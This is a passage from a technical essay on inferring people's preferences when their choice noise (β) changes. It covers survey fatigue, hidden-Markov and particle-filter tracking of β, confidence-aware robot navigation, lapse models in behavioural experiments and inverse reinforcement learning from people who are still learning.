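The estimated β can also fall because tastes move apart. Suppose everyone starts out preferring the river route by 1 and chooses at β = 1. Later, half prefer it by 3 and the rest prefer the road by 1. The average preference for the river is still 1, but the share of river trips drops from 73% to 61%. A model that assumes everyone has the same tastes then gives an estimate of β = 0.45, although everyone still chooses at β = 1. Gajderowicz and Grotkowska, in *Polarization of Tastes*, make a related point about surveys in which the estimated spread of tastes grows from task to task. Earlier work attributed this growth to a harmful effect of long surveys, but it can also appear when the population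 polarises and each respondent remains consistent.

Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2012), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, attribute much of the disagreement between studies to how their models treat differences between respondents. They asked people about changes in the management of Polish forests and fitted several models that gave each task its own β. The models differed in whether tastes and noise levels could vary between respondents. The size of the apparent learning and fatigue effects depended on which differences the model allowed, especially when the analysis used too few tasks. In the table above, the result for the British sample similarly changes from a 61% rise with the plain logit to a 13% fall with the mixed logit.

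Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, also allowed the pattern over time to differ between people. They interviewed 624 adults in Ireland and Northern Ireland, who each chose sixteen times between doing nothing and schemes to save rare fish in a lake at some cost in tax. The researchers divided the choices into three blocks, made up of the first eight, the next four and the last four.

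When they assumed the same pattern for everyone, β was 12% lower in the last block than in the middle one, a significant fall that looks like ordinary fatigue. They then used the model to sort people into four groups, in which β was constant, differed in the first block, differed in the last, or differed in both. About 78% fell into the constant group. Among the others, β rose in the last block instead of falling, to more than thirty times its middle value, and in the first block it was more than forty times that value.

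Changes of that size mean choices almost without error, which practice is unlikely to explain. A person who follows a simple rule for a while, such as always picking the scheme that saves the most species, would produce such changes. Campbell and colleagues found some support for a change of method when they also let tastes vary between blocks. In that model, which fitted best, about two-thirds of people kept both their tastes and their β, about 17% changed their tastes and a similar share changed their β. The typical amount people would pay to save one species was about €25 in the models that kept each person's tastes constant, whether or not β could change, and about €40 in the best-fitting model. In the models where only tastes could change, the estimates for many people were above €80, which the researchers considered doubtful.

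Campbell and colleagues tried several boundaries between the blocks and kept the split that generally improved the fit most. This selection makes the differences between blocks look more certain than they are.

### When to assume a schedule

A schedule is a reasonable assumption when there is independent reason to expect a steady change and t measures its cause. Someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm for the first time will almost certainly improve over the first dozen attempts, and the number of attempts is a sensible measure of her practice. In surveys, there is no such general reason to assume that respondents get worse, at least up to sixteen tasks.

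With many respondents and a random task order, the analyst can first estimate a separate β for each task or block, and adopt a smooth formula only if the estimates follow one. The mixed logit and a model with several groups are useful checks because they let people differ. If the schedule for β disappears in these models, it probably didn't describe any individual respondent. Calibration tasks repeated through the session give more direct evidence.

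One person's answers are rarely enough to estimate her schedule. Suppose she makes sixteen choices between options that differ in value by 1, and her β stays at 1. If the observer fits the power form, the standard large-sample approximation gives the estimate of c a standard error of about 0.7. That is too large to tell c = 0.5 from c = −0.5, so the observer can't tell whether she is improving or tiring. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take answers from about 55 people like her, all with the same c.

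For a single person, the inference depends mostly on the prior on c. A prior centred on zero leaves the direction open. An observer who allows only positive values, on the grounds that people learn, will find learning in any record and will have to explain a late run of mistakes another way, perhaps as a weak preference. Naming a change in advance can also presuppose its direction, though less visibly. Campbell and colleagues called a different β in the first block "learning" and a different β in the last block "fatigue" before they fitted the model. Yet the people assigned to the group with both effects chose most consistently at the beginning and the end. The researchers then suggested that fatigue might have set in early and learning late, which the estimates allow but do not establish.

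A schedule also leaves out anything that happens between two choices. If the commuter goes away for two weeks after choice 40, each smooth formula gives nearly the same β for choice 41 as for choice 40, whether she comes back rested or out of practice.

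## Noise as a hidden state tracked over time

When the commuter comes back after two weeks away, an observer can judge from her first few mornings whether she is rested or out of practice. If β follows a schedule, the observer cannot use that evidence to update it. To do so, the observer can treat β as a hidden state, a quantity that changes from one choice to the next and that the observer can infer only from her choices.

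Such a model combines the Boltzmann rule with a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next β. If the next β depends only on the current one, the result is a hidden Markov model. The transition rule limits how fast β is likely to change, but it doesn't fix in advance when β will rise or fall.

### Drifting and switching

The random walk that Ashwood and colleagues used for reward weights can also describe β. Applied to log β, which keeps β positive, the rule is

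log β_t = log β_{t−1} + η_t,

where η_t comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ = 0.1, β typically changes by about 10% from one choice to the next and by a factor of about 2.7 over a hundred choices. The model can follow slow fatigue without a formula for its course. An observer who lets both β and the reward weights drift still has to tell the two apart.

A switching model, in which β jumps between a few fixed levels, suits lapses of attention better. The simplest version has an attentive level and a careless one, with the same small probability of switching in either direction after each choice. If that probability is 0.1, each spell lasts ten choices on average. A random walk with σ = 0.1 would typically need about 530 choices to get from β = 2 to β = 0.2, so inference based on it would attribute most of a ten-choice lapse to chance.

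The two models also handle the commuter's absence differently. Suppose her β can switch each morning with probability 0.1, whether or not anyone is watching. An observer who was 85% sure that she was attentive when she left will be only 52% sure that she is attentive when she returns. Under the random walk, the observer's central estimate stays the same, but the uncertainty around it grows.

A switching rule also lets us learn about β from one choice each morning. Unless she is as likely to switch as to stay, a long record of choices determines how often she switches and the ratio between the two levels of β, but not the scale of the reward.

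### Inferring the reward and the noise path together

Suppose the reward function R stays fixed while β moves. The joint posterior over the reward and the whole noise path is

P(R, β_1, …, β_T | c_1, …, c_T) ∝ P(R) P(β_1) Π_{t≥2} P(β_t | β_{t−1}) Π_t P(c_t | R, β_t),

where c_t is the choice at time t. An observer who only wants the reward has to add this up over every possible path. With ten levels of β and a hundred choices there are 10^100 paths, far too many to list.

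The forward recursion gets the same sum without listing them. It keeps one number for each pair of a reward and a current β, starting with

f_1(R, β) = P(R) P(β) P(c_1 | R, β),

and updates the numbers after each choice:

f_t(R, β) = P(c_t | R, β) Σ_{β′} P(β | β′) f_{t−1}(R, β′).

The sum on the right moves the observer's belief about β forward by one step, and the factor in front multiplies it by the probability of the new choice under each β. Two paths that reach the same β at time t have the same probabilities for everything after t, so the observer can merge them. With ten levels of β, each update takes about a hundred multiplications per candidate reward. Summing f_T(R, β) over β and normalizing over R gives the posterior for R.

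### One mistake or four

In the first case, an observer already knows that the commuter prefers the river by 1. The commuter's β is either 2 or 0.2, each equally likely at the start, and it switches with probability 0.1 between choices. At β = 2 she takes the better route 88% of the time, and at β = 0.2 she does so 55% of the time. A correct choice therefore multiplies the odds in favour of β = 2 by 1.60, and an error divides them by 3.78. Before each new choice, the observer allows for a switch by changing p, the current probability that β = 2, to 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

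The table shows the belief that β = 2 after ten correct choices and then after a run of errors, alongside the same belief under a model in which β is either 2 or 0.2 but can't change.

| Choices so far | β can switch | β cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten correct | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Then one error | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Then a second error | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Then a third error | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Then a fourth error | 0.05 | 0.35 |

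One error takes the belief that she is careful below one half if β can switch, but it takes four if β is constant. The constant model gives the ten earlier correct choices full weight because they reflect the same β as the errors. The switching model gives them less weight because β may have changed since most of them were made. Under the switching model, the belief also levels off at about 0.85 however long she goes without a mistake, because she could have become careless since her last choice and a careless commuter is still right more than half the time.

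The switching probability controls how readily the observer infers that a person's attention has changed. At 0.1, a single error is enough to make the observer doubt that she is attentive, even though she errs 12% of the time when she is. A smaller probability would produce fewer false alarms but slower detection of real lapses.

Now suppose the observer doesn't know which route she prefers, and starts out thinking it equally likely that the river is better by 1 or that the road is better by 1. She turns left toward the river ten times and right four times. In one version, the right turns are her last four choices. In the other, they fall on mornings 3, 6, 9 and 12. The entries are the odds in favour of the river.

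| Assumption about β | Right turns at the end | Right turns spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 163,000 to 1 | 163,000 to 1 |
| Either 2 or 0.2, constant | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Switches between 2 and 0.2 | 51 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

The order of the turns makes no difference in the two constant models. If β is constant but unknown, four errors in fourteen choices suggest that she was careless throughout, so the ten left turns lose most of their weight as evidence. In the switching model, a lapse at the end can explain the four right turns, and the left turns can still count as careful choices. This explanation is less probable when the right turns are scattered, because each would need its own lapse. Four right turns at the start would also give 51 to 1, because in this model a change from careful to careless is as likely as the reverse.

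### Past data or all the data

The beliefs in the first of those tables come from filtering, which uses only the choices made so far. Smoothing uses the later ones too. It adds a backward pass through the record, which starts from g_T(R, β) = 1 and computes how well each β at time t fits everything that came afterwards:

g_t(R, β) = Σ_{β′} P(β′ | β) P(c_{t+1} | R, β′) g_{t+1}(R, β′).

Multiplying f_t by g_t and rescaling gives the smoothed belief at time t.

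After ten correct choices and an error, the filter gives a probability of 0.48 that she was attentive during the error. If ten more correct choices follow, smoothing raises this to 0.77, and the error looks like an ordinary slip. If three more errors follow instead, smoothing lowers it to 0.13. Those errors also lower the probability that she was attentive on the tenth morning, when she chose correctly, from 0.85 to 0.46, because her lapse may have started a little before the first error.

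A robot that must act during a session can only filter, estimating the person's current noise level from the choices made so far. Someone who analyses the finished session can also smooth, using later choices to revise the earlier estimates, and should do so before deciding which stretches were careless. The backward pass used for smoothing doesn't change the posterior for the reward R, which already takes every choice into account by the end of the forward recursion.

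### Tracking a random walk with particles

The recursion needs a finite list of β values, but a random walk can reach any positive number. One solution is to use a fine grid on which β usually moves to a neighbouring value. Another is a particle filter, which represents the belief by thousands of guesses, called particles. After each choice, the observer weights every particle by the probability it gave to that choice, draws a new set in proportion to the weights, and moves each particle by a random step. *Estimating Internal Variables and Paramters of a Learning Agent* (Samejima, Doya and colleagues, 2003) used this method early on to estimate the hidden parameters of a reinforcement learning model.

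*Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* (Ger, Nachmani and colleagues, 2024) compares a neural network with two baselines, a particle filter and a maximum-likelihood fit that holds the parameters constant. In the task, choosers pick between two options with uncertain payoffs, and both β and the learning rate can change from trial to trial. The network was trained to estimate these parameters on 2,000 simulated choosers. On thirty new simulated choosers, it estimated β more accurately than both baselines.

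The comparison disadvantaged the particle filter, which assumed that parameters drift slowly. The network was trained on simulated choosers whose parameters sometimes jumped to entirely new values, and such jumps are improbable under slow drift. Ger and colleagues then applied the network to 101 people, 33 diagnosed with bipolar disorder and 34 with depression. It predicted their next choices better than the constant-parameter model did, and its advantage over both baselines came mainly from the people with a diagnosis. A real person's true β is unknown, so in this test the researchers could check only the predicted choices.

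### Robots that doubt their own predictions

The most practical use of a tracked β has been in robotics. The quadcopter of Fisac and colleagues, whose predictions became less certain when someone walked around a coffee spill, keeps a probability distribution over about ten β values spaced evenly on a log scale. It updates the distribution by Bayes' rule after each observed movement. Between observations, a small smoothing step moves the distribution gradually back toward uniform, so older movements count for less. This is the switching model with about ten levels instead of two.

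In the model, the value of a step is the negative of the sum of the distance it covers and the distance then left to the goal. If a person is four metres from her goal, a one-metre step straight toward it leaves three metres, while a one-metre step to the side leaves 4.12. The direct step is about 75,000 times as probable as the sidestep at β = 10, but only 1.06 times as probable at β = 0.05. One sidestep is therefore enough to reduce the estimated probability of β = 10 to nearly zero.

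Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by sixteen people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. The quadcopter planned routes to keep the predicted chance of a collision below 1%. The researchers compared tracking β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10.

- **Known goal, clear floor.** All three versions did about equally well.
- **Coffee spill missing from the robot's map.** The robot that tracked β almost always kept a safe distance, and it also arrived sooner than the other two. Fixing β at 0.05 did not buy safety, since that robot came closer to the people than the adaptive one did.
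- **Triangular walk to two known goals and back to an unlisted starting point.** The three versions kept similar distances, and the robot that tracked β arrived several seconds sooner.

The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, and the prediction model assumes that people ignore it. People might behave differently near a real one. The group did fly a small drone around a person to show that the system runs on hardware.

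The forgetting step has a simple general form. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, mix a little of the initial belief b_0 into the current belief b before each new observation:

b_new(β) = (1 − ε) b(β) + ε b_0(β).

With two levels and an even initial belief, this is the same as switching with probability ε/2, so the commuter's filter above corresponds to ε = 0.2. If the initial belief is uneven, later beliefs drift back toward it, so the prior on β keeps influencing the estimate long after the first observations.

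Their predictor is a neural network that forecasts a car's steering and acceleration as a bell curve centered on the most likely action. They divide the curve's variance by β, which ranges from 0.03 to 1. At β = 1 the robot uses the forecast unchanged, and at β = 0.03 the variance is 33 times as large. Dividing the variance by β matches the Boltzmann rule if the value of an action falls with its squared distance from the forecast.

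Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two recorded traffic scenes that the network's training data covered poorly. In one, a car made a U-turn from the far right lane. An approaching self-driving car that tracked β detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time, while one that fully trusted the network detected it at 10 metres and crashed. In the other, a driver ran a stop sign, and the detection distances were 48 metres with tracking and 6 metres with full trust. Because they picked the scenes as hard cases and tuned the lower limit on β by hand to work in both, the results demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how often it would help.

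In both scenes, confidence fell immediately and recovered as the forecasts improved. Raising the lower limit on β slowed the recovery. A driver's action that exactly matches the network's forecast is 33 times as probable under β = 1 as under a lower limit of 0.03, but only ten times as probable as under a lower limit of 0.1. The closer the two values of β are, the more observations it takes to tell them apart.

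*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the idea to highway traffic, starting with a uniform belief over several confidence levels. Its β runs in the opposite direction to the Boltzmann model's, so predictions are uniform at infinite β rather than at β = 0.

### How fast the belief can adapt

When a person's rationality changes, a robot that relies on a tracked β may act on a wrong estimate until its belief catches up. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate the shortest time this can take. They treat the robot's belief as the state of a dynamical system and the person's actions as its control inputs, then work backwards from the desired belief to find the actions that reach it soonest.

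In their example, a robot in a bookstore expects a pedestrian to walk to the door. It considers two values of β, 0 and 1, and observes her every 0.45 seconds. Across 1,010 starting positions, a robot with an even prior took 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, to become 90% sure that β = 0, meaning that its model doesn't explain her movements. It took longer with a prior that favoured β = 1.

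Much of the variation came from the layout of the room. In the open space near the door, she can walk directly away from the door, which makes it clear that she isn't heading there. In a cramped corner, every step that avoids the furniture is consistent with walking either to the door or elsewhere. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that the robot should be more careful around people in such corners, and that it must replan faster than these times to react soon enough.

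These are best cases, in which the person moves in the way that reveals the mismatch fastest. Someone who wanders will take longer to reveal it. The calculation also uses plain Bayesian updating, with no forgetting to limit the robot's confidence in the person. After a minute of predictable behavior, the robot therefore starts out very confident that the person will stay predictable, just as it took four errors for the constant model to rate the commuter as unreliable.

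### Tracking goals and β at once

In all these cases the robot already has a single model of what the person wants. Fisac and colleagues also describe a joint belief over β and the reward's parameters, such as which of several places the person is heading for. This belief follows the same recursion as the joint posterior above, with the goal in place of R. The difficulty is computing time, because the robot has to predict where the person may go under every combination of β and goal.

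Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, speed this up with a graphics processor. Their program draws 8,192 pairs of a goal and a β from the current belief, simulates a walker following each pair for several steps, and counts where the walkers end up. With five β values and ten goals, a ten-step prediction for one person takes 0.008 seconds. They report a 300-fold speed-up over a plain version on an ordinary processor, but part of that comes from compiling the code. The speed-up over compiled code on the ordinary processor is about 29-fold.

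A wheeled robot used the predictions to patrol a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres while up to five people walked between goals unknown to the robot. With five people and 21 possible goals, it updated its predictions eleven times a second. At first, the predictions for several people covered most of the free floor and made the robot too cautious, so the researchers changed the predictions to rule out fast movement by anyone standing still.

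Lu and colleagues describe goals and β as states that can change, but their update has no transition step. They reset the belief to uniform when a person leaves a goal. Between resets, if a shopper stops halfway to check her phone, the evidence from her stopping has to outweigh everything the robot inferred from her earlier steps. The researchers saw some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behavior. They also noticed that people often adjusted their own paths to the robot, which the model doesn't allow for.

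### When low β hides a missing reward

These robots mainly predict where someone will go, and they use β to measure confidence in the model. If a person heads for a place the model doesn't include, the robot can keep its distance without knowing why she turned. An observer who wants to learn her reward needs to know why, but a low β leads the observer to ignore the choices that reveal what the model lacks.

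Suppose a third route, a lane to a bakery, opens at the commuter's junction. The observer considers only two rewards, one that gives the river a value of 1 and one that gives the road a value of 1, with 0 for everything else. The commuter takes the lane ten mornings in a row. Each of those choices has a probability of 0.11 at β = 2 and 0.31 at β = 0.2, under either reward. If the observer assumes β is constant, the evidence favors β = 0.2 over β = 2 by about 44,000 to 1. The observer therefore concludes that the commuter hardly cares where she goes, but the odds between the river and road rewards haven't changed.

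But someone who chooses almost at random would rarely take the same lane ten times in a row. If the observer had listed a reward that gives the lane a value of 1, the record would have been about 11,000 times as probable under that reward with β = 2 as under the careless explanation. The filter did not detect this because it compares the β values only with one another, so the best of them can still explain her choices poorly.

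The observer can check for this by testing whether the choices made at low β look random. Careless errors should be scattered across the options, while choices driven by a missing reward should repeat or depend on something in the surroundings, as the sidesteps did at the coffee spill. Fisac and colleagues suggest re-estimating the model of the person when confidence falls. For reward learning, that would mean adding candidate rewards before discarding any data.

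The problem is harder to notice when β can switch than when it is constant. If a constant β is low, the whole record looks noisy and the observer has reason to be suspicious. A switching model can assign a low β to only the mornings that don't fit and keep a high β for the rest, so the overall fit still looks good. The four right turns at the end of the earlier record may have been a lapse, or the commuter may have found something on the road that she likes better.

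### Lapses in behavioural experiments

Psychologists use the same method to separate attentive from inattentive stretches of an experiment. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, assume that a participant is always in one of two states. In the Engaged state she chooses by whatever model the researcher has for the task, usually a Boltzmann rule with its own β. In the Random state she picks every option with equal probability, as at β = 0. One parameter gives the probability of leaving the Engaged state on each trial, and another gives the probability of returning to it. The forward recursion computes the probability of each state from the earlier trials, and the probability of each choice is the average of its probabilities in the two states, weighted by how probable each state is.

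The usual alternative is a constant lapse rate, in which every choice has the same probability ε of being random. This is a special case of the two-state model in which the next state doesn't depend on the current one. The difference matters when lapses are clustered. Suppose someone answers 180 questions attentively and 20 at random. A model with a constant lapse rate would estimate ε at about 0.10. If all 20 random answers came in one block, the two-state model would estimate the probability of starting a lapse at about 0.006 per question and confine the noise to that block.

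Li and colleagues simulated 3,000 participants learning which of two options was rewarded more often, with the better option switching every fifty trials. Each participant had one lapse of random length. A model with constant noise underestimated how well participants chose when they were engaged and overestimated it during the lapse. The two-state model recovered the true learning parameters more accurately, though its advantage was small when the lapse took up less than a fifth of the session.

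They then refitted four published data sets, each with a model from earlier research. The table compares the two-state and constant-noise versions of each model using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds two points for the two-state version's extra parameter and is lower for better models.

| Task | Participants | Average change in AIC | Median gain in fit | Estimates that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
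| Foraging with changing payoffs | 48 mice | −8.31 (p = 0.0002) | 0.29% | Learning rate for rewarded actions, forgetting rate |
| Iowa gambling task (four decks of cards) | 504 adults | −2.79 (p < 0.0001) | 1.21% | β |
| Learning with a working memory load | 91 adults | −1.43 (p = 0.83) | 0.16% | Learning bias for unrewarded actions, tendency to repeat choices |
| Two-step task (each trial has two linked choices) | 151 young people and adults | −3.04 (p = 0.47) | 0.30% | β for the second choice |

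The gains were small for most participants and large for a few. That would explain why the average improved in the last two tasks even though the test across participants showed no reliable difference. In simulations from the fitted models, the two versions also reproduced the participants' behaviour about equally well.

The changes in the estimates matter more for interpreting β. A model with constant noise accounts for a run of random choices by raising ε and lowering β for the whole session. When the Random state accounts for those choices instead, β describes only the engaged trials, and its estimate rose significantly in two of the four data sets. The commuter's two inattentive mornings in twenty lowered her constant β in the same way.

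Li and colleagues tested whether the Random state corresponds to inattention, which a better fit alone doesn't prove. They compared the state with reaction times, which the model had not used and which were available for the last two tasks in the table. In both tasks, participants were least likely to be engaged on trials with unusually short or long reaction times, as one would expect if they were clicking through or were distracted. The relationship held between participants and from trial to trial within each participant.

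The data contained few random trials, which made it hard to estimate how quickly people return from a lapse. Two states are a simplification, although the method can accommodate more. The experimenters set the payoffs themselves, so they did not have to infer what anyone wanted. If the reward were unknown, purposeful choices could be wrongly attributed to the Random state, just as the trips to the bakery were attributed to a low β.

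The method also assumes that participants keep learning during a lapse. Someone in the Random state still registers the payoff of every option she picks, but her choices ignore what she has learned. Li and colleagues assume this because the calculation is intractable otherwise, but a person who isn't paying attention probably misses some of the payoffs too. She would then make mistakes even after her attention returned, because of what she had failed to learn.

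## People who are still learning

A person can choose attentively and still choose badly because she doesn't yet know what her options are worth. A newcomer who has walked the river path once, in the rain, may avoid it for weeks and later come to love it. Her early choices differ from her later ones but aren't necessarily noisier.

### Wrong beliefs at a constant β

To model such a person, we can replace the true values in the Boltzmann rule with r̂_t(a), what she believes at time t that option a is worth:

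P_t(a) = exp(β r̂_t(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r̂_t(b)).

Here β is constant, and the commuter's choices change only because her beliefs do. Suppose she chooses at β = 2 and the river path is better by 1, but a neighbour has told her it is dull. She starts by believing the road is better by 0.5, so she takes the river path on only 27% of mornings. Once she has learned the truth, she takes it on 88%.

Her early errors are systematic. A changing β ≥ 0 can't produce them, because someone who knows that she prefers the river takes it at least half the time at every β. If an observer sees her turn left on five of the first twenty mornings and on nine of ten later ones, the totals are fourteen left turns and sixteen right turns. An observer who assumes that she knew the routes all along and chose at β = 2 will put the odds at 55 to 1 that she prefers the road, even though she takes the river nine times in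 ten by the end.

A learner is harder to recognise if she does not start out preferring the worse option. If she first believes that the river is better by 0.25 and later by 1, her share of river trips at β = 2 rises from 62% to 88%. A person who knew the true difference from the start but whose β rose from 0.5 to 2 would behave identically.

An observer can distinguish ignorance from carelessness (a low β) by looking at the newcomer's other choices. Ignorance concerns particular options, so she should still choose reliably between breakfast cereals she has eaten for years, whereas a low β would affect that choice too. Describing the routes to her accurately should correct ignorance but not carelessness. A learner also reacts to outcomes. If she avoids the river for a week after one flooded morning, that is evidence that she is updating her beliefs, because a schedule for β can't explain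 her reaction.

### Choosing variably on purpose

A learner may also try an option that currently looks worse in order to find out more about it. This exploration resembles noise, but it can get her more of what she wants than always taking the option that looks best.

In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023) studied when people vary their choices. They used a bandit task, in which players choose repeatedly between options, like slot machines, and must discover each option's average payoff. Everyone played under three conditions: a reference condition with fixed average payoffs, a stochastic one in which payoffs varied more around fixed averages, and a volatile one in which the averages drifted. The researchers recruited two samples of 200 adults online and excluded those who did no better than chance in any condition,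 which left 154 and 142.

The researchers fitted a model with two sources of variability, the temperature (1/β) and learning noise. Learning noise is random error in the person's estimates, and it grows with the size of each update. A person with a lot of learning noise may choose consistently according to estimates that are wrong.

In the volatile condition, people chose at a lower β and learned more precisely than in the other two. Both changes make sense, because an option that was worse yesterday may be better today, and each payoff gives information about the change. In simulations, a given temperature reduced reward less in the volatile condition than in the other two, and a given amount of learning noise reduced it more. People's adjustments roughly offset these differences. In both the stochastic and the volatile condition, they lost about 4% of the reward advantage they could have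 had to variable choice and about 12% to learning noise.

People with a higher temperature switched between options much more often (a rank correlation of 0.71), while those with more learning noise switched slightly less often (−0.14). Frequent switching is therefore a poor test of whether someone has learned the values correctly.

Everyone played the reference condition first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the differences between it and the other conditions. That doesn't apply to the comparison between the stochastic and volatile conditions, whose order varied and which showed the same pattern. A more serious limit is that the model counts every choice against the estimated values as exploration, whether it was a careless key press or a deliberate test. Lee and colleagues note that people explore little or not at all when they can see what the unchosen option would have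 paid. An observer could use this as a check. If the commuter still varies her route when she gets a daily report on the one she didn't take, curiosity is probably not the reason.

### Simulating a learner for each candidate reward

The observer usually sees what a learner does but not how much she enjoyed it. Giles and Chan get around this by noting that each candidate reward function implies what she would have felt. Their algorithm works as follows:

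1. It gives every candidate reward function its own simulated learner, all starting with the same estimates.
2. For each recorded trajectory, it computes how probable the recorded actions were for each simulated learner and updates the probability of each candidate accordingly.
3. It fills in the rewards that the trajectory would have brought under each candidate, and each simulated learner updates its estimates from them before the next trajectory.

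The simulated learners choose by the Boltzmann rule with a constant β, so only their estimates change.

A change in a learner's behaviour can reveal a lot about what she prefers. Suppose she chooses twice between two actions, A and B. Action A yields an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana otherwise, and action B does the reverse. An observer wants to know which fruit she prefers. Her first choice reveals nothing, because she has no experience yet. But if she gets an apple and then repeats the action, she probably liked the apple, and if she switches, she probably didn't.

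Giles and Chan measure the evidence by mutual information, the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty. An observer who learns for certain which of two equally likely preferences is right gains 1 bit. In the table, the preferred fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β is 2. The learner's estimates start at 0, and after her first fruit she sets her estimate for the action that produced it to that fruit's value.

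| ε | Information from two choices by someone who knows the actions | Information from two choices by a learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.79 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.20 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

At ε = 0.5, the action doesn't affect which fruit the person gets. An informed person knows this and chooses at random, so her choices reveal nothing about her preference. A learner wrongly thinks that her action caused the fruit she got, and how she reacts to it reveals which fruit she prefers.

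By watching a person learn, an observer can sometimes distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping and so produce the same informed behaviour. In the earlier example, mud worth −1 followed by a garden worth 3 produced the same informed choices as mud worth 0.8 followed by a garden worth 1. Suppose the commuter learns by Q-learning, which moves her estimate for an action toward the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the place it leads to. On her first walk, her estimate for the place beyond the mud is still 0. If she replaces her old estimate for turning left with this sum, the new estimate is −1 under the original reward and 0.8 under the shaped one. With β = 2 and an estimate of 0 for the road, she turns left again with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.83 in the second.

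Giles and Chan tested this on a problem with four states and four reward functions that differed only by shaping. The observer learned nothing from informed demonstrators but, at β = 5, became practically certain of the true reward after watching a learner. This result depends on knowing the learner's initial estimates. A learner with the original reward who initially expected the place beyond the mud to be worth 2 would also value the first step at −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and would behave just like a learner with the shaped reward and initial estimates of 0.

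The larger test used a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward was a whole number from 0 to 4, which made 25 candidate pairs of rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. The researchers varied the probability that a move went sideways. At β = 2, the learner could be more informative than the informed demonstrator, but at β = 10 the informed demonstrator was more informative.

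In a further set of small random problems, a single trajectory from a learner carried less information about rewards than one from an informed demonstrator, but the learner's whole record carried more. An informed demonstrator repeatedly shows the best route, whereas a learner's changes of behaviour show how much she liked each of the many things she tried.

All this requires the observer to know that the person is learning. In the grid at β = 2, Giles and Chan had the observer treat a learner as informed, and an informed demonstrator as a learner. After 181 trajectories, the observer's average probability for the true reward was barely above its prior of 4% in both cases. The earliest trajectories contributed most to the error, because a learner and an informed person differ most at the start. Letting people practise before recording them, as many experimenters do, therefore avoids part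 of the problem.

Getting the details of learning wrong usually did less harm than ignoring learning altogether. The researchers varied a parameter λ, which mixes Q-learning (λ = 0) with learning from the total reward that followed each action (λ = 1). When the true λ was 0.5, the inferred probability of the true reward was at least 20% for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the largest mismatches did about as badly as ignoring learning.

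These results all come from simulations in which the observer knew β and the learner's starting estimates. The simulations also tested tolerance within only one family of learning rules, and a real person's rule may fall outside it.

### Inferring the reward from improvements

An observer can also compare the learner's whole policy at two stages of learning. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the learner receives the entropy bonus of the maximum causal entropy model and improves in steps. At each step she works out the value of every action, assuming she will keep following her old policy π₁ afterwards. She then adopts a new policy π₂, which chooses actions by applying the Boltzmann rule to those values.

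Under this assumption, two successive policies are enough to recover a reward function:

r̄(s, a) = (1/β) [log π₂(a | s) + γ E KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and E averages over the states s′ that the action may lead to. The first term reflects how strongly the improved policy favours the action. The second corrects for the old policy she assumed when valuing what comes next. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̄ equals the true reward up to potential shaping, so both have the same best policy.

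In the earlier example with the clearing, the river path leads to four tracks, one of which ends at a garden worth 3, and the road is worth 2. A commuter who starts by choosing at random everywhere and improves once at β = 0.5 will turn left 68% of the time and pick the garden track 60% of the time. From these probabilities, the formula correctly gives the garden route a reward exactly 1 higher than the road's, even though she is still far from choosing well.

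The researchers first tested the method in a small grid world, where the observer knew both policies exactly. The learner's improved policy scored 0.72, and an observer who optimised the recovered reward reached the maximum of 5.68. They then tested it with learners that used different methods, and gave the observer only a sample of 1,000 moves after each improvement.

| Learner's method | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
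|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration (the assumed method) | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps toward the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer assumed β = 1.4, while the learners that used soft policy or value iteration had a β of 3.3. This mismatch did little harm because the formula uses β only to rescale every reward. The observer scored lower than the learner only with Q-learning, though the difference was within the spread between runs.

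Jacq and colleagues also tested their method on four simulated robots. They scored the observer on a scale where 0 is the performance of the learner's first observed policy and 1 is that of its last. The observer scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 on three of the robots but −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Hopper often falls over early in training, and the researchers suspect that the inferred reward was high for lying on the ground. The other three scores are high partly because the researchers stopped the learners before they reached their best, which left room for the observer to overtake them.

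The main difficulty with people is that the method assumes every change is an improvement. If the commuter gets tired between two recordings, the method will treat her later, more careless policy as the better-informed one and underestimate how much she prefers the garden. People also change a little after every experience rather than in distinct steps, and Jacq and colleagues expect this continuous updating to make the problem harder.

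Later methods assume a different kind of learning step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that raises her reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) makes a similar assumption and uses only recorded trajectories, but requires the observer to know the size of the learner's steps.

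### Helping someone who is still finding out

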